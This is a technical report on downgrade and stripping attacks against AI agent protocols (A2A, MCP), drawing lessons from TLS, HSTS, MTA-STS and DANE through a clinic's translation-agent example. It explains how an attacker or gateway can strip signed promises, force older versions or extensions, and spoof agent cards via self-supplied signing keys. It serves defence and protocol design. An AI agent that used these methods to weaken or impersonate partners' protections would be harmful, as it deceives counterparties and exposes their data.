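**HSTS** (HTTP Strict Transport Security) lets a website tell the browser, over a secure connection, to use only encrypted connections to that site for a set period, such as 90 days. The browser remembers the instruction and must follow it until the period ends, even if later responses lack it, so an attacker can't cancel it by deleting it from those responses. To withdraw it, the site must send a period of zero over a secure connection. The first visit has no protection because the browser has nothing to remember yet. A company can also block its own users by mistake.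 If it applies the rule to all its subdomains, browsers that remember the rule can't reach any that lack working encryption. Hodges et al. suggest that server software set the period to zero by default, so that nobody turns HSTS on by accident.

**Preloaded lists** protect the first visit to a site because the browser already has the rule. Browsers come with a list of sites that have promised encryption, as APNIC's *hsts preload adoption and challenges* (2023) explains. An entry can last indefinitely, so a site listed by mistake has to wait for the browser's maker to correct it. Mozilla reduced that risk when it built Firefox's list from Chrome's by connecting to every listed site and keeping only those that still sent a valid HSTS instruction with a long enough period.

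**DANE** publishes the promise in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates domain names into network addresses. The receiving domain publishes a record of the key or certificate its mail server uses, and DNSSEC protects the record with digital signatures. DNSSEC can also prove that a record does not exist, so an attacker can't delete the record and pretend there never was one, even at first contact. The promise lasts as long as the domain publishes the record. If the domain changes its key without updating the record, senders that check DANE hold the mail back and may eventually return it. DANE's main drawback is that it requires DNSSEC, which APNIC estimates around 5% of domains use.

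**MTA-STS** was designed for domains that find DNSSEC impractical. The domain announces in ordinary DNS that it has a policy, and senders fetch the policy from a secure web address. *SMTP MTA Strict Transport Security (MTA-STS)* (Margolis, Risher and colleagues, 2018) lets senders remember a policy for up to a year and recommends refreshing it daily. As with HSTS, a missing announcement doesn't cancel a remembered policy. But an attacker who blocks the announcement at first contact can hide the policy, and the sender then delivers mail as if the domain had none.

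Honest domains often misconfigure MTA-STS. Ashiq and colleagues found that 29.6% of the 68,030 domains with an MTA-STS record in September 2024 had an error in their setup. Only 3.2% of those faulty domains would have lost mail from senders that enforce the policy. Most of the others lost protection, and their operators could easily have missed the error because mail still arrived.

To withdraw the promise safely, a domain should first publish a policy with the mode "none" and a short lifetime, wait until senders' cached copies of the old policy expire, and only then delete everything. Ashiq and colleagues found that none of the eight most popular policy-hosting companies followed this procedure when a customer left.

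Few domains use MTA-STS. About 0.1% of the mail domains in the study had MTA-STS records. *MTA-STS adoption*, by URIports, which sells MTA-STS hosting, reports a figure of 0.7% for the top million domains in January 2026, more than double the share two years earlier. Large providers such as Google and Microsoft use MTA-STS, so it probably covers a much larger share of messages than of domains.

About 45% of the policies URIports counted were in testing mode, in which senders report failures but may still deliver the message. URIports considers testing a transitional phase because that share has stayed stable for three years. A stable share could also mean that many domains never leave testing mode. Anyone who starts with warnings should set a date for moving to refusal.

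### Applying the remedies to agents

The clinic's agent could copy HSTS by remembering whether the firm's card was signed and which promises it contained. It would then refuse to send letters if a later card lacked the signature or any of those promises. *TLS in the wild* (2015) proposed a similar scheme for mail, where clients refuse plain-text connections to servers that used STARTTLS before. The receiving server doesn't have to promise anything, so the clinic could do this without the firm's cooperation.

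Relying on memory has two weaknesses. If an attacker has already stripped the first card, the clinic remembers the stripped version as normal. And because the firm never said how long its promises would last, the clinic can't tell an attack from a change of mind. To address the second problem, a firm that stops offering human approval could borrow an idea from MTA-STS and publish a signed card saying so, instead of deleting the line. If firms did this consistently, a line that disappeared without such a card would always be suspicious.

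Alternatively, the firm could state in DNS that all its cards are signed. With DNSSEC, this would protect even the first contact. An agent registry could hold the same statement, but it should be separate from the registry that holds the cards. Otherwise, whoever controls the registry could delete both the signature and the statement.

A contract can do the same job without new technology. The clinic and the firm would agree on the signing key, the promises the card must contain, and how much notice the firm gives before changing either. The clinic would have the key before first contact, so it would reject a stripped card immediately. If the firm changed its key without telling the clinic, letters would stop until someone fixed the mismatch.

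Mail operators make such arrangements with business partners, but Dukhovni and Hardaker explain that they are rare, because mail servers constantly contact new domains and nobody can configure them all by hand. This is less of a problem for a clinic with three translation partners, but it applies fully if the clinic wants its agent to find new partners by itself, which is one of the main reasons for having A2A.

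Most of these measures appear to be only analogies so far:

| Measure | Precedent | Status for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Remember that a card had a signature | HSTS | Analogy; a client can do it alone, but A2A has no standard field for how long the owner will keep signing |
| Ship a list of agents whose cards must be signed | Preloaded lists | Analogy |
| Publish a signing requirement in DNS or a registry | DANE, MTA-STS | Analogy; not part of the A2A card |
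| Compare an extension's address with a value fixed in advance | Preloaded lists | The check missing in the AP2 downgrade |
| Turn away parties that don't support an extension | None of the above | In A2A, but only the remote agent's owner can require it |
| Fix the requirement by contract | Arrangements between mail operators | Possible now, outside the protocol |

When each client invents its own requirements, the firm can't know which clients will keep a record of its promises, so it can't tell which ones it will lock out when it changes its card.

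### Strictness and reach

The case for tolerating missing protection is that it lets protection spread. Between January 2014 and April 2015, the encrypted share of Gmail's outgoing messages rose from 52% to 80%, and that of its incoming connections from 33% to 60%, without anyone having to refuse mail. Durumeric and colleagues conclude that providers could not refuse unencrypted mail until nearly every server supported STARTTLS. Even when an attacker can strip the encryption, it still protects against anyone who only listens.

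However, tolerance removes much of the incentive to improve. Durumeric and colleagues found that fewer than 35% of mail servers with STARTTLS had certificates a sender could use to authenticate them. They suggest that operators had little reason to buy and maintain certificates that nobody checked. *TLS in the wild* recommends that large providers study what would happen if they refused insecure connections, because refusal might push smaller providers to fix their certificates. Google (2015) responded more mildly to the stripping results by working with an industry association to strengthen encryption while keeping it optional.

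An incident from October 2014 supports both sides. The encrypted share of Gmail's outgoing mail fell from 73% on October 8 to a low of 50% on October 14, the day researchers disclosed the POODLE attack. Durumeric and colleagues suspect that administrators broke their encryption while trying to turn off the vulnerable version. A strict rule would have stopped almost a quarter of Gmail's outgoing mail. Because the rule was tolerant, that mail went out unencrypted, and few of the people who wrote it would have known.

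HSTS, DANE and MTA-STS are a compromise because they are strict only towards parties that have promised to support encryption. Mail operators still disagree about how much reach to give up for stricter security. In a survey by Ashiq and colleagues, 51 of the operators who compared DANE with MTA-STS considered DANE superior. One called MTA-STS "actively harmful" because offering a weaker alternative reduces the pressure to adopt DNSSEC. Others preferred MTA-STS because DNSSEC was too complex to manage. The survey recruited from specialist mailing lists, so its respondents were unusually committed operators.

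Strictness seems easier to justify for agents than it was for email, at least for confidential work. A mail server has to deliver to whatever address the user typed, but the clinic can usually choose another translator. A2A also has far fewer old systems to accommodate than email had in 2002. The case for reach is strongest for low-risk tasks, where the clinic loses partners under a strict rule and gains little protection.

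### The clinic's 100 possible partners

Suppose 100 translation agents could take the clinic's work, and ten of them handle Somali. The table shows what happens if the clinic refuses every unsigned card. The numbers are illustrative and assume that half of the signers also promise to store nothing, and that the owners of the ten Somali agents each decide independently whether to sign.

| Owners who sign | Partners excluded | Partners left | Left if the clinic also requires the storage promise | Chance that no Somali partner is left |
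|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 5 | 35% |
| 20% | 80 | 20 | 10 | 11% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10 | 90 | 45 | Practically zero |

The total can be misleading, as the last column shows for the signature rule alone. Twenty partners may be enough for a common language, but at the same signing rate, the clinic has about a one-in-nine chance of finding no partner for Somali.

Errors would shrink the list further. If signers made mistakes as often as MTA-STS domains do, about 15 of the 50 signers in the third row would fail the check despite being honest. The real number would probably be lower, because an MTA-STS domain has to keep its DNS record, policy file and mail servers consistent, while signing a card involves fewer parts.

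The rule also doesn't make the remaining partners more honest. If four of the 100 firms lie about storage and sign as often as the rest, a 50% signing rate leaves about two liars among 50 partners, which is still 4%.

If the clinic refuses only firms whose signature has disappeared since the last contact, it keeps nearly all 100 partners, but at a 20% signing rate the rule protects its dealings with only 20 of them. That is reasonable for appointment reminders. For letters with a diagnosis, the strict rule is better, because the clinic can use a human translator if no agent qualifies, but it can't take back a diagnosis it has already sent. A contract with one or two Somali translators would cover the language most likely to be left without a partner.

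The clinic should also decide now at what signing rate it will extend the strict rule to reminders. Otherwise the tolerant rule may stay in place, as it has in email. More than twenty years after STARTTLS appeared, almost all the sending domains in Ashiq and colleagues' sample still accepted any certificate.

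## Agreeing on versions and features without being pushed to weaker ones

The clinic's agent refuses anything below the clinic's required minimum. Above that minimum, the two agents must still agree on a protocol version and optional features, and the clinic wants the best combination both support. Browsers and web servers face the same problem every time they open a TLS connection. Researchers have been finding ways to defeat their solution since the 1990s, so its failures are well documented.

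### How a TLS handshake picks a version and a cipher

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the client and the server choose their encryption methods and create shared keys. Alashwali and Rasmussen describe the handshake of TLS 1.2 for the usual case, in which only the server proves its identity. When the two sides use Diffie-Hellman, a method for creating a shared secret over an open line, the main steps are:

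1. The client sends the highest TLS version it supports, a random number, and a list of cipher suites in order of preference. A cipher suite is a named combination of algorithms for creating keys, encrypting data and detecting changes. The client can also ask for extensions.
2. The server replies with the version and cipher suite it has chosen, a random number of its own, and those requested extensions that it supports.
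3. The server sends its certificate and its half of the key material. It signs the key material together with both random numbers.
4. The client sends its half of the key material, and both sides compute the same secret.
5. Each side sends a Finished message containing a checksum of the transcript, which is the full set of handshake messages as that side saw them. Nobody can compute the checksum without the shared secret.

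The first two messages are sent unprotected, because the two sides have no keys yet. The two sides check for tampering afterwards by comparing checksums of the transcript in the Finished messages. If an attacker deletes the strong cipher suites from the client's list, the client and the server end up with different transcripts, so their checksums don't match and the connection ends. SSL 3.0 introduced this check. In SSL 2.0, an earlier predecessor of TLS, an attacker could cut the list down to its weakest entry unnoticed.

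However, the secret that protects the checksum comes from the same negotiation that the checksum is supposed to verify. An attacker who can push the two sides onto a weak enough key exchange can work out the secret and forge both Finished messages. The checksum also covers only a single handshake, so it can't detect interference with an earlier attempt.

### Why the final check was not enough

**Retries outside the handshake.** The POODLE attack, published in 2014, exploited the way many web browsers handled failed handshakes. If a handshake failed for any reason, they tried again with an older version, in order to reach servers that couldn't handle the new one. An attacker could block the first message of each attempt until the browser offered only SSL 3.0. A flaw in how SSL 3.0 pads encrypted data then let the attacker decrypt parts of the session, such as login cookies. The Finished check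 passed because the browser really had offered SSL 3.0 in the last handshake, and the transcript didn't include the failed attempts.

Export-grade ciphers date from when the United States restricted the export of strong encryption. They limit public keys to 512 bits, which modern computers can break. By 2015, most up-to-date browsers had dropped them, but many servers still supported them. Bhargavan's *Protecting TLS from Legacy Crypto* dates two attacks on these ciphers, FREAK and Logjam, to March and May of that year.

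In Logjam, the attacker replaces the client's list with one that contains only export-grade suites. The server picks one, and the attacker edits the reply so that the client sees an ordinary suite. The server's signature in step 3 covers the key material but not the name of the suite, so it still verifies. A client that accepts keys of any size continues with a 512-bit key, which the attacker breaks in time to forge the Finished messages. FREAK similarly weakens RSA key exchange, an older method, but it works only if a bug makes the client accept a weak key it never requested.

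Both attacks need a server that still supports export-grade ciphers. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) cites internet-wide scans in which such servers were common.

**Old versions can endanger new ones that share their keys.** DROWN (2016) can succeed against a server with a strong 2048-bit key if another server uses the same key and still supports SSL 2.0. The attacker sends crafted messages to the SSL 2.0 server and uses its responses to recover a secret that the client encrypted for the other server. The variant that Alashwali and Rasmussen analyse also relies on a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library. There, the attacker first edits the handshake so that the two sides choose RSA key exchange, then recovers the secret and forges the Finished messages.

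Alashwali and Rasmussen classify downgrade attacks by what the attacker weakens, what kind of flaw allows it, how the attacker interferes, and how much damage results. The table applies the first three criteria to these attacks, based on their descriptions.

| Attack | What the attacker weakens | Flaw | Method | Why the Finished check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POODLE | Version | Implementation: the browser retries with older versions | Dropping messages | It covers only the last attempt |
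| FREAK | Algorithm | Implementation: the client accepts a weak key it didn't request | Modifying messages | The attacker can forge it |
| Logjam | Algorithm | Design: the signature leaves out the chosen suite | Modifying messages | The attacker can forge it |
| DROWN | Algorithm | Trust model: two servers share a key | Modifying messages | The attacker can forge it |

The damage category separates "broken" security, where the attacker can immediately read or alter data, from "weakened" security, where the two sides end up with an option they like less. Thirteen of the fifteen attacks in the survey led to broken security. Losing a promise from an agent card is closer to weakened security. The clinic's letter doesn't leak at that moment, but the firm is no longer obliged to delete it.

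### Terrapin and the limits of a proof

SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote computers, protects its choice of algorithms better than TLS 1.2. Both sides sign all the messages that determine the choice, at least when the client logs in with a public key. Bhargavan and colleagues proved in 2016 that this prevents downgrades if the signatures are strong and the keys belong to honest parties. *Terrapin Attack* (2023) nevertheless demonstrated a downgrade of SSH's extensions.

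*Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (2026) traces the attack to two design flaws. The server's signature covers only part of the handshake, so an attacker can insert an optional message that the client ignores. SSH also numbers its messages to detect missing ones but, unlike TLS, doesn't restart the count when encryption begins. The inserted message puts the client's count one ahead, so the attacker can delete the first encrypted message and the numbers match again. If that message held the server's list of extensions, the client carries on as though the server had none.

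This doesn't refute the 2016 proof, which was about the choice of algorithms. SSH sends the extension list after that choice, outside the part of the protocol that the proof modelled. Similarly, a signed agreement between agents on the A2A version wouldn't protect the clinic's deletion note if the note travels in a later, unsigned message.

### Downgrade security in symbols and in words

Bhargavan and colleagues wanted a definition that allows weak options, because real protocols need to support several versions and algorithms. When a protocol lacks a good way to choose among them, developers invent their own, as browser makers did with their retries. The definition therefore depends on whether an attacker can change which one is chosen.

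It uses the following terms:

- A session $\pi$ is one party's side of an exchange. Its partner $\pi'$ is the session in the opposite role with the same unique identifier.
- $\pi.\mathit{cfg}$ is the party's configuration, which includes the options it accepts and its preferences among them.
- $\pi.\mathit{mode}$ is the combination of options that the session ends up with.
- $\mathit{Nego}_r$ is a function that takes the two configurations and returns the mode they should produce when no attacker interferes. The subscript $r$ is the session's role, client or server.
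- $\mathit{DP}$ is a condition that picks out the pairs of configurations for which the protocol promises protection.

A session $\pi$ has suffered a downgrade if it has completed and has a partner $\pi'$ such that

$$\mathit{DP}(\pi.\mathit{cfg}, \pi'.\mathit{cfg}) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi.\mathit{mode} \neq \mathit{Nego}_r(\pi.\mathit{cfg}, \pi'.\mathit{cfg}).$$

Under this formula, an attack succeeds if the two parties were in the same exchange, the protocol's guarantee covered their configurations, and they still got something other than what they would have chosen without interference. A protocol is downgrade secure if an attacker has only a negligible chance of causing this. The formula doesn't include strength, so any departure from the proper choice counts, whether or not the result is weaker.

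Suppose the clinic and the translation firm both support A2A 1.0, A2A 0.3 and an extension for retention limits, and both prefer the newer version with the extension. $\mathit{Nego}$ then returns "1.0 with retention limits". It is a downgrade if they end up with 0.3, or with 1.0 without retention limits.

How much downgrade protection a protocol guarantees depends on $\mathit{DP}$. An SSH client is protected if it requires authentication and accepts only honest keys and strong signature algorithms, regardless of which weak options the server supports. A TLS 1.2 client can't protect itself this way, because Logjam works whenever the server supports weak Diffie-Hellman keys. If both sides enable an entirely insecure option, Bhargavan and colleagues see no sound cryptographic way to stop an attacker from forcing it on them.

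Bhargavan and colleagues prove that when downgrade security holds, authentication depends only on the options that the parties would choose by themselves. A firm could then keep an old version for old clients without endangering newer ones.

An example in the paper shows what the parties to a protocol have to sign. One party proposes a list of options, and the other picks one and signs its pick. If an attacker removes the strong options from the list in transit, the second party honestly picks a weak one, and its signature is still valid. To prevent this, the first party signs its proposal, and the second signs the proposal it received together with its choice.

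### How TLS repaired its negotiation

RFC 7507, an internet standard from 2015, deals with the retries behind POODLE. When a browser retries with an older version, it adds a special value to its list of cipher suites to signal that it supports something newer. If the server also supports something newer, the retry was unnecessary, and the server breaks off the connection. An old server doesn't recognize the value and ignores it, which does no harm because the retry is meant for old servers.

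In TLS 1.3, the server signs the handshake transcript, including the client's list, with its long-term key, so an attacker who breaks the session's temporary keys can no longer hide a change to that list. But Bhargavan and colleagues found that draft 10 of TLS 1.3, which already had this signature, didn't stop an attacker from moving both sides to TLS 1.2, where the signature covers less. A check that exists only in the new version can't protect the choice between the new version and the old one. *Beyond the Mandate* describes an AP2 downgrade with much the same problem.

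To solve this, the designers made servers that support TLS 1.3 put a fixed pattern into their random number when they receive a request for TLS 1.2 or older. A client that offered 1.3 and sees the pattern knows that someone changed its offer, and stops. The attacker can't remove the pattern, because TLS 1.2 servers already sign the random numbers in step 3. The pattern doesn't help if the two sides use TLS 1.2 with RSA key exchange, where the server signs nothing during the handshake.

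Draft 10 also restarted the transcript whenever the server asked the client to retry, so an attacker could inject a retry request to change the choice of keys. Later drafts continue the transcript across retries.

The most reliable fix is to remove old versions and weak ciphers, because an attacker can't force an option that neither side will use. Removal has to be thorough, though. In FREAK, clients had stopped offering export-grade ciphers, but their software still accepted the weak keys. In DROWN, an operator could have upgraded one server and forgotten another with the same key. Removal also cuts off anyone who still needs the old version.

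### How A2A agents choose a version and extensions

In A2A, the remote agent's card lists the versions it supports in order of preference, and the client picks one. The client MUST send its choice in the `A2A-Version` header of every request. The agent MUST then follow the rules of that version or return an error, and it MUST treat an empty value as version 0.3. A second header, `A2A-Extensions`, lists the extensions the client wants to use for that request.

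The card's signature covers the agent's list of versions and extensions, provided the owner signs the card and the client checks the signature. A sample card from A2A's Python developer kit, which Ghumare reproduces, offers each of its three transport methods under both 1.0 and 0.3. A signature on such a card would confirm that the firm supports both versions, but not which one a given request should use. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines no separate signature for the client's choice and doesn't require the agent to sign a record of what it received.

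TLS prevents an outsider from changing the headers in transit, but many organizations run gateways that decrypt incoming traffic, inspect it and pass it on. If a misconfigured gateway at the firm drops the version header from the clinic's request, the firm's agent has to treat the request as version 0.3. An agent that no longer supports 0.3 would return an error, so removing the old version helps here as it does in TLS. The clinic might also notice the switch, because 1.0 changed the message format enough to break every program written to read 0.3. However, the developer kits' compatibility mode for 0.3 could hide the difference.

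The clinic would lose less protection by falling back to 0.3 than one might expect. According to Ghumare, cards have had a signature field since 0.3, and 1.0 added an exact method for producing and checking the signature. Under 0.3, two honest parties could therefore disagree about whether a signature is valid. But a clinic that has already checked the card keeps the benefit of that check when a later request goes out as 0.3.

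The extensions header matters more, because promises about data would depend on it. Suppose the firm offers the retention extension as optional, and the header disappears from the clinic's request. The firm's agent then handles the letter as if the clinic had never asked for a limit, and doing so follows the specification. If the firm marked the extension as required, its agent would have to return an error.

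A2A messages and results can list the extensions they use, so the clinic could check whether the retention extension appears in the reply, but by then it has already sent the letter. Sending a harmless text first would show that the extension works, but wouldn't guarantee that it applies to the next request. Each A2A request states its version and extensions afresh, whereas a TLS handshake fixes the choice for the whole connection.

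Two details in the specification make a required minimum harder to apply:

- Clients and agents MUST ignore patch numbers when they choose a version. If version 1.0.1 corrected a security rule in 1.0.0, the clinic couldn't use the version header to insist on the correction.
- After logging in, a client SHOULD replace the public card it has stored with the extended card. The extended card can list different capabilities, so the clinic's agent needs to check its minimum again at that point.

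The specification advises clients that need the latest features to request specific versions and avoid automatic fallback. The advice is meant to prevent "silently losing functionality", but it works equally well for security. Because it is only advice, the clinic has to check how its own software is configured.

### How MCP handles the same choice

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no opening handshake. MCP's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) explains that each request states its own version, and the server accepts or rejects each request independently. If the server doesn't support that version, it returns an error with a list of the versions it supports, and the client SHOULD retry with a version they both support. Under these rules, neither the server's list nor the client's choice is signed.

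The Model Context Protocol (MCP) treats a missing version more strictly than A2A does. Under *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which covers MCP over the web, a server MUST reject a request without the version header unless it still supports clients from before the June 2025 revision, in which case it MAY read the request as the March 2025 revision. The November 2025 revision, quoted in koic's *Default missing MCP-Protocol-Version to 2025-03-26 in StreamableHTTPTransport* (2026), was looser. Under that revision, a server with no other way to identify the version SHOULD assume the March 2025 one. koic's change made MCP's Ruby developer kit follow this looser rule in June 2026, so software written only months ago may still follow it.

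MCP also requires the version to appear in both the header and the body of a request, and the server MUST reject the request if the two differ. This catches a gateway that changes only the header, but not one that changes both.

A client that supports both the new revision and older ones may try the new one first. If it gets an error specific to the new revision, it stays with that revision and corrects its request. If the error is empty or unfamiliar, it falls back to an older revision. This resembles the browser retries that POODLE exploited, except that browsers fell back after any failure and this client checks the error first. A faulty gateway can also produce an unfamiliar error, and the fallback rules lack a signal like the one in RFC 7507, which would let the server recognize an unnecessary fallback.

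The client SHOULD also remember whether a server uses the new revision or an older one. As with HSTS, this protects later connections only if no attacker interfered with the first one.

The July 2026 revision made several changes that matter for safety metadata, which Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists. A client that falls back to the November 2025 revision loses some of them:

- **Extension declarations.** The field in which clients and servers declare their extensions is new, so a promise that depends on it would disappear along with every other extension.
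- **Cache limits.** Servers now have to mark certain results as "public" or "private", which controls whether shared intermediaries may cache them. This is the nearest thing in core MCP to the clinic's limit on storage.
- **Matching headers.** A gateway that applies rules based on a request's headers can now rely on the server to compare them with the body. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that such gateways reject older versions, where nobody makes that comparison.
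- **Login checks.** Clients have to check which authorization server a login response came from, if the response identifies one, and they must not reuse credentials with a different server. A careful client can do both under older revisions too.

If only one side supports an extension, that side MUST either fall back to core MCP or reject the request. The clinic's software can therefore stop if the retention extension is missing, but software that continues without it also complies.

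The developer kits make this choice differently. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the TypeScript kit keeps using the 2025 protocol unless a developer asks for the new one. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* describes the kit's automatic mode, which connects with whichever generation it finds. According to Model Context Protocol, a change submitted to the C# kit adds a setting for the oldest acceptable version, and the client stops with an error if the version is older. That setting is a required minimum, but it covers only the version, so the clinic would need a similar rule for extensions.

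| | A2A 1.0 | MCP, July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the supported versions listed? | In the agent card | In an error, or in a reply to a query |
| What if a request has no version? | The agent must read it as 0.3 | The server must reject it, unless it still supports clients from before June 2025 |
| Does a signature cover the list? | Only if the owner signs the card and the client checks it | No |
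| Does a signature cover the choice? | No | No |
| What do older versions lack? | An exact method for signing cards | Extension declarations, cache limits and the header check |

These are gaps in what the specifications protect, and none of them amounts to a demonstrated attack.

### What a signed negotiation would look like

The repair from Bhargavan and colleagues' small example would carry over to agents fairly directly. Before sending a letter, the clinic's agent would send a signed list of the versions and extensions it wants, along with a fresh random number. The firm's agent would sign and return a statement containing that list and number, its own options, and its choice. The clinic would send the letter only if the statement matched what it had sent and met its required minimum. The random number would stop anyone from passing off an old reply as a new one. To avoid Terrapin's problem,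 the statement would have to cover everything the clinic cares about, including the retention limit, and identify the task it applies to.

Neither protocol has such a step. It would add an exchange before each task, or at least each series of tasks, and MCP has just removed its handshake so that servers can treat every request separately. The step would also have to work between parties that don't support it yet, so it would need something like the TLS 1.3 marker, placed in a part of the exchange that older software already signs. In A2A, the obvious place is the signed card, where the firm could state that its agent always confirms the negotiation. A client that didn't get a confirmation would then know to stop.

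A clinic with three translation partners can more simply agree with each partner on one version and one set of extensions, and refuse everything else. Bhargavan and colleagues note that a protocol with only one possible mode is obviously secure against downgrades. The approach works only if the clinic's agent refuses to fall back, and the firm's agent marks the retention extension as required and rejects requests that lack the version header. Upgrades then take more coordination, because both organizations have to change their settings at about the same time.

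### Where the comparison with TLS breaks down

All of these defences depend on both ends wanting the stronger option. The definition of downgrade security takes the two configurations as given and covers only changes an attacker makes to the result. If the translation firm would rather keep the letters, it can leave the retention extension out of its configuration. $\mathit{Nego}$ then returns a mode without the extension, the two agents agree on it, and by the definition no downgrade has happened. Signing the whole negotiation wouldn't help, because the firm would willingly sign it.

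A translation firm might benefit from weaker terms, for example by using stored letters to improve its models or by not paying a human reviewer. Web server operators rarely have such a motive. A bank gains nothing when an eavesdropper reads its customers' sessions, so its weak settings usually result from neglect or from old clients it still wants to serve.

Software can also enforce an agreement on encryption in a way that it can't enforce a promise. If a browser and a server agree on a strong cipher, the browser has to decrypt what the server encrypts, so it couldn't read the data if the server secretly used a weaker cipher. If the firm agrees to delete each letter, the clinic's software has no part in the deletion, and the exchange looks the same to the clinic whether or not the firm keeps its word.

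Weaker terms are also harder to identify. Cryptographers broadly agree on which ciphers are stronger, so a TLS client can come with a sensible order of preference. No such order ranks a firm that stores nothing but has no human reviewer against one that has a reviewer but keeps logs for 30 days. The definition allows several equally acceptable results, but the clinic would still have to decide which ones those are, and it may decide differently for a reminder than for a diagnosis.

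Insiders have weakened TLS connections too. Many companies and antivirus products use proxies that end a browser's encrypted connection and open a second one to the website. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite measurements in which 10–40% of such connections offered the website ciphers already known to be broken. The Finished check covers each connection separately, so the browser can't detect that the second one is weak. An agent in the middle of a delegation chain is in the same position as the proxy.

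The TLS repairs still limit what a reluctant firm can pretend. Suppose its signed card lists version 1.0 and the retention extension, but its agent tells the clinic that it supports only 0.3. The clinic can see the contradiction and stop. If the firm had also signed the clinic's list of requested extensions, it couldn't later deny receiving the request for a retention limit. If a firm openly offers only weak terms, the clinic has no contradiction to detect, and its only protection is to apply its required minimum and send the letter to someone else.

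## Checking who signed an agent card and whether it is current

Several of the defences so far assume the clinic can check the signature on the translation firm's agent card. A2A 1.0 has exact rules for this check, and the developer kits include code for it. But a card that passes may still come from an impostor or be months out of date.

### From a card to a checked signature

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but two programs can write the same card with different spacing or field order. The signer and the client therefore both convert the card to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it. Agent cards are written in JSON, and A2A uses the canonical form that Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman define in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785).

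The signature itself follows RFC 7515, Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Signature (JWS)*. It comes with a short protected header that identifies the algorithm and the key, and it covers both this header and the card. A careful client would then take these steps:

1. Take a signature from the card, and stop if there is none.
2. Find the public key. The header contains a key identifier and sometimes a web address from which to download the key.
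3. Check that the client accepts the algorithm in the header.
4. Remove the signatures and any fields that A2A's rules on default values exclude.
5. Put the rest into canonical form.
6. Check the signature against the header and the canonical card.
7. Check that the key belongs to the organization the client expected.

The list of mandatory steps in *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* does not include restricting the algorithms or matching the key to an expected organization.

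The canonical form has no spaces between elements, and its field names are in alphabetical order. Lists keep their original order, which matters because a card lists its interfaces in order of preference. If an attacker moved the version 0.3 interface to the front, the signature check would fail. Rundgren and colleagues also forbid duplicate field names. Otherwise, if a card had two descriptions, one program might check the first while another acted on the second.

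A2A itself added the step of removing default values, which looks like the step most likely to go wrong. An empty list of skills stays in because that field is mandatory, but an empty list of extensions is removed. A `false` for streaming stays in if the owner set it explicitly. Rundgren and colleagues expected canonical JSON to avoid the trouble developers had with signatures on XML, an older text format, partly because JSON has no default values. A2A reintroduces them, so two programs could prepare the same card differently for signing, and a genuine card would then fail the check.

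Restricting the algorithms matters because whoever sends the card also writes the header that names the algorithm. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020) describes downgrade attacks on a related format in which some libraries accepted the value "none" and skipped the signature check. A client can prevent this by fixing a list of accepted algorithms in advance and using each key with only one of them.

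### What the check reports after a change

Here is a shortened card for the translation firm's agent. (A real one needs eight fields.)

```json
{
  "name": "Letter Translator",
  "description": "Translates medical letters. Keeps no copies.",
  "version": "2.3.0"
}
```

In canonical form, it becomes a single line:

```json
{"description":"Translates medical letters. Keeps no copies.","name":"Letter Translator","version":"2.3.0"}
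```

Suppose someone with access to a registry changes the promise but leaves the signature in place:

```json
{"description":"Translates medical letters. Keeps copies for 30 days.","name":"Letter Translator","version":"2.3.0"}
```

The signature no longer matches. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for a framework for building agents, lists the error messages a developer would see. Applied to this card, they are:

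| What happened | What the client reports |
|---|---|
| Only the spacing or the order of the fields changed | No error |
| Someone changed or deleted the promise | "No valid signature found" |
| Someone signed the card with a key the client doesn't accept for it | "No valid signature found" |
| The signer used an algorithm the client doesn't accept | "No valid signature found" |
| Someone deleted the signature | "AgentCard has no signatures to verify." |

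The message doesn't show which line changed, what it said before, or whether the cause was an attack or a firm changing its key without telling anyone. To find out, the clinic could compare the rejected card with the last good copy it kept. AG2 advises developers to stop after a failure instead of trying again, which avoids giving an attacker a fallback to exploit.

Once a developer turns on signature checking, AG2's client rejects every unsigned card, so an attacker can't get past the check by deleting the signature. The client also checks cards loaded from a registry or from disk, and it checks the extended card before it replaces the public one. A clinic that checked only the card it first downloaded would miss changes to the extended card or to a card loaded from a registry or disk.

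### Cards that supply their own key

The main weakness is in how the client finds the key. The web address in the header, a parameter called `jku`, lets a client check cards from firms it has never dealt with. But whoever writes the card also chooses the address, so an impostor can publish a card in the translation firm's name, sign it with their own key, and give the address of that key. A client that fetches the key from that address will find the signature valid.

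The client has to download the key over TLS and check the server's identity, but this confirms only that the key came from the address in the card. Jones warns that unless the client authenticates the origin of the key, "it is unknown what party signed the message".

Lotfi and colleagues list this as the "JWS Key Trust Model Gap", one of the eleven weaknesses in their A2ABreak analysis, and classify it as a spoofing risk. They didn't formally model it, but it is easy to confirm from the specification, which has no mandatory step connecting the key to an organization. A2A allows clients to keep a store of trusted keys but doesn't require it.

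Lotfi and colleagues propose a rule for skill attesters that applies equally well to the firm's own signature. The client should accept keys only from trust anchors it configured in advance, and never trust a key address just because it is in the card.

Clients can still download keys. Sheffer and colleagues suggest checking the key's address against a list of allowed locations. They wanted to prevent a malicious address from making the client send requests it shouldn't, but the list can also tie a key to a known firm.

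| Where the clinic gets the key | What a valid signature shows | What happens when the firm changes its key |
|---|---|---|
| Any address in the card | Someone signed this text | The client accepts the new key, as it would an impostor's |
| An address the clinic approved for this firm | Someone signed it with a key published at the firm's address | The client downloads the new key |
| The firm itself, for example in a contract | Someone with the firm's private key signed it | The check fails until the clinic installs the new key |

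An approved address is easier to maintain, but anyone who takes over the address can replace the key. If the key comes from a contract, the firm can change it without an interruption by signing its card with both the old and the new key for a while. AG2's client accepts a card if at least one signature is valid, so the clinic can switch to the new key at any point during that period.

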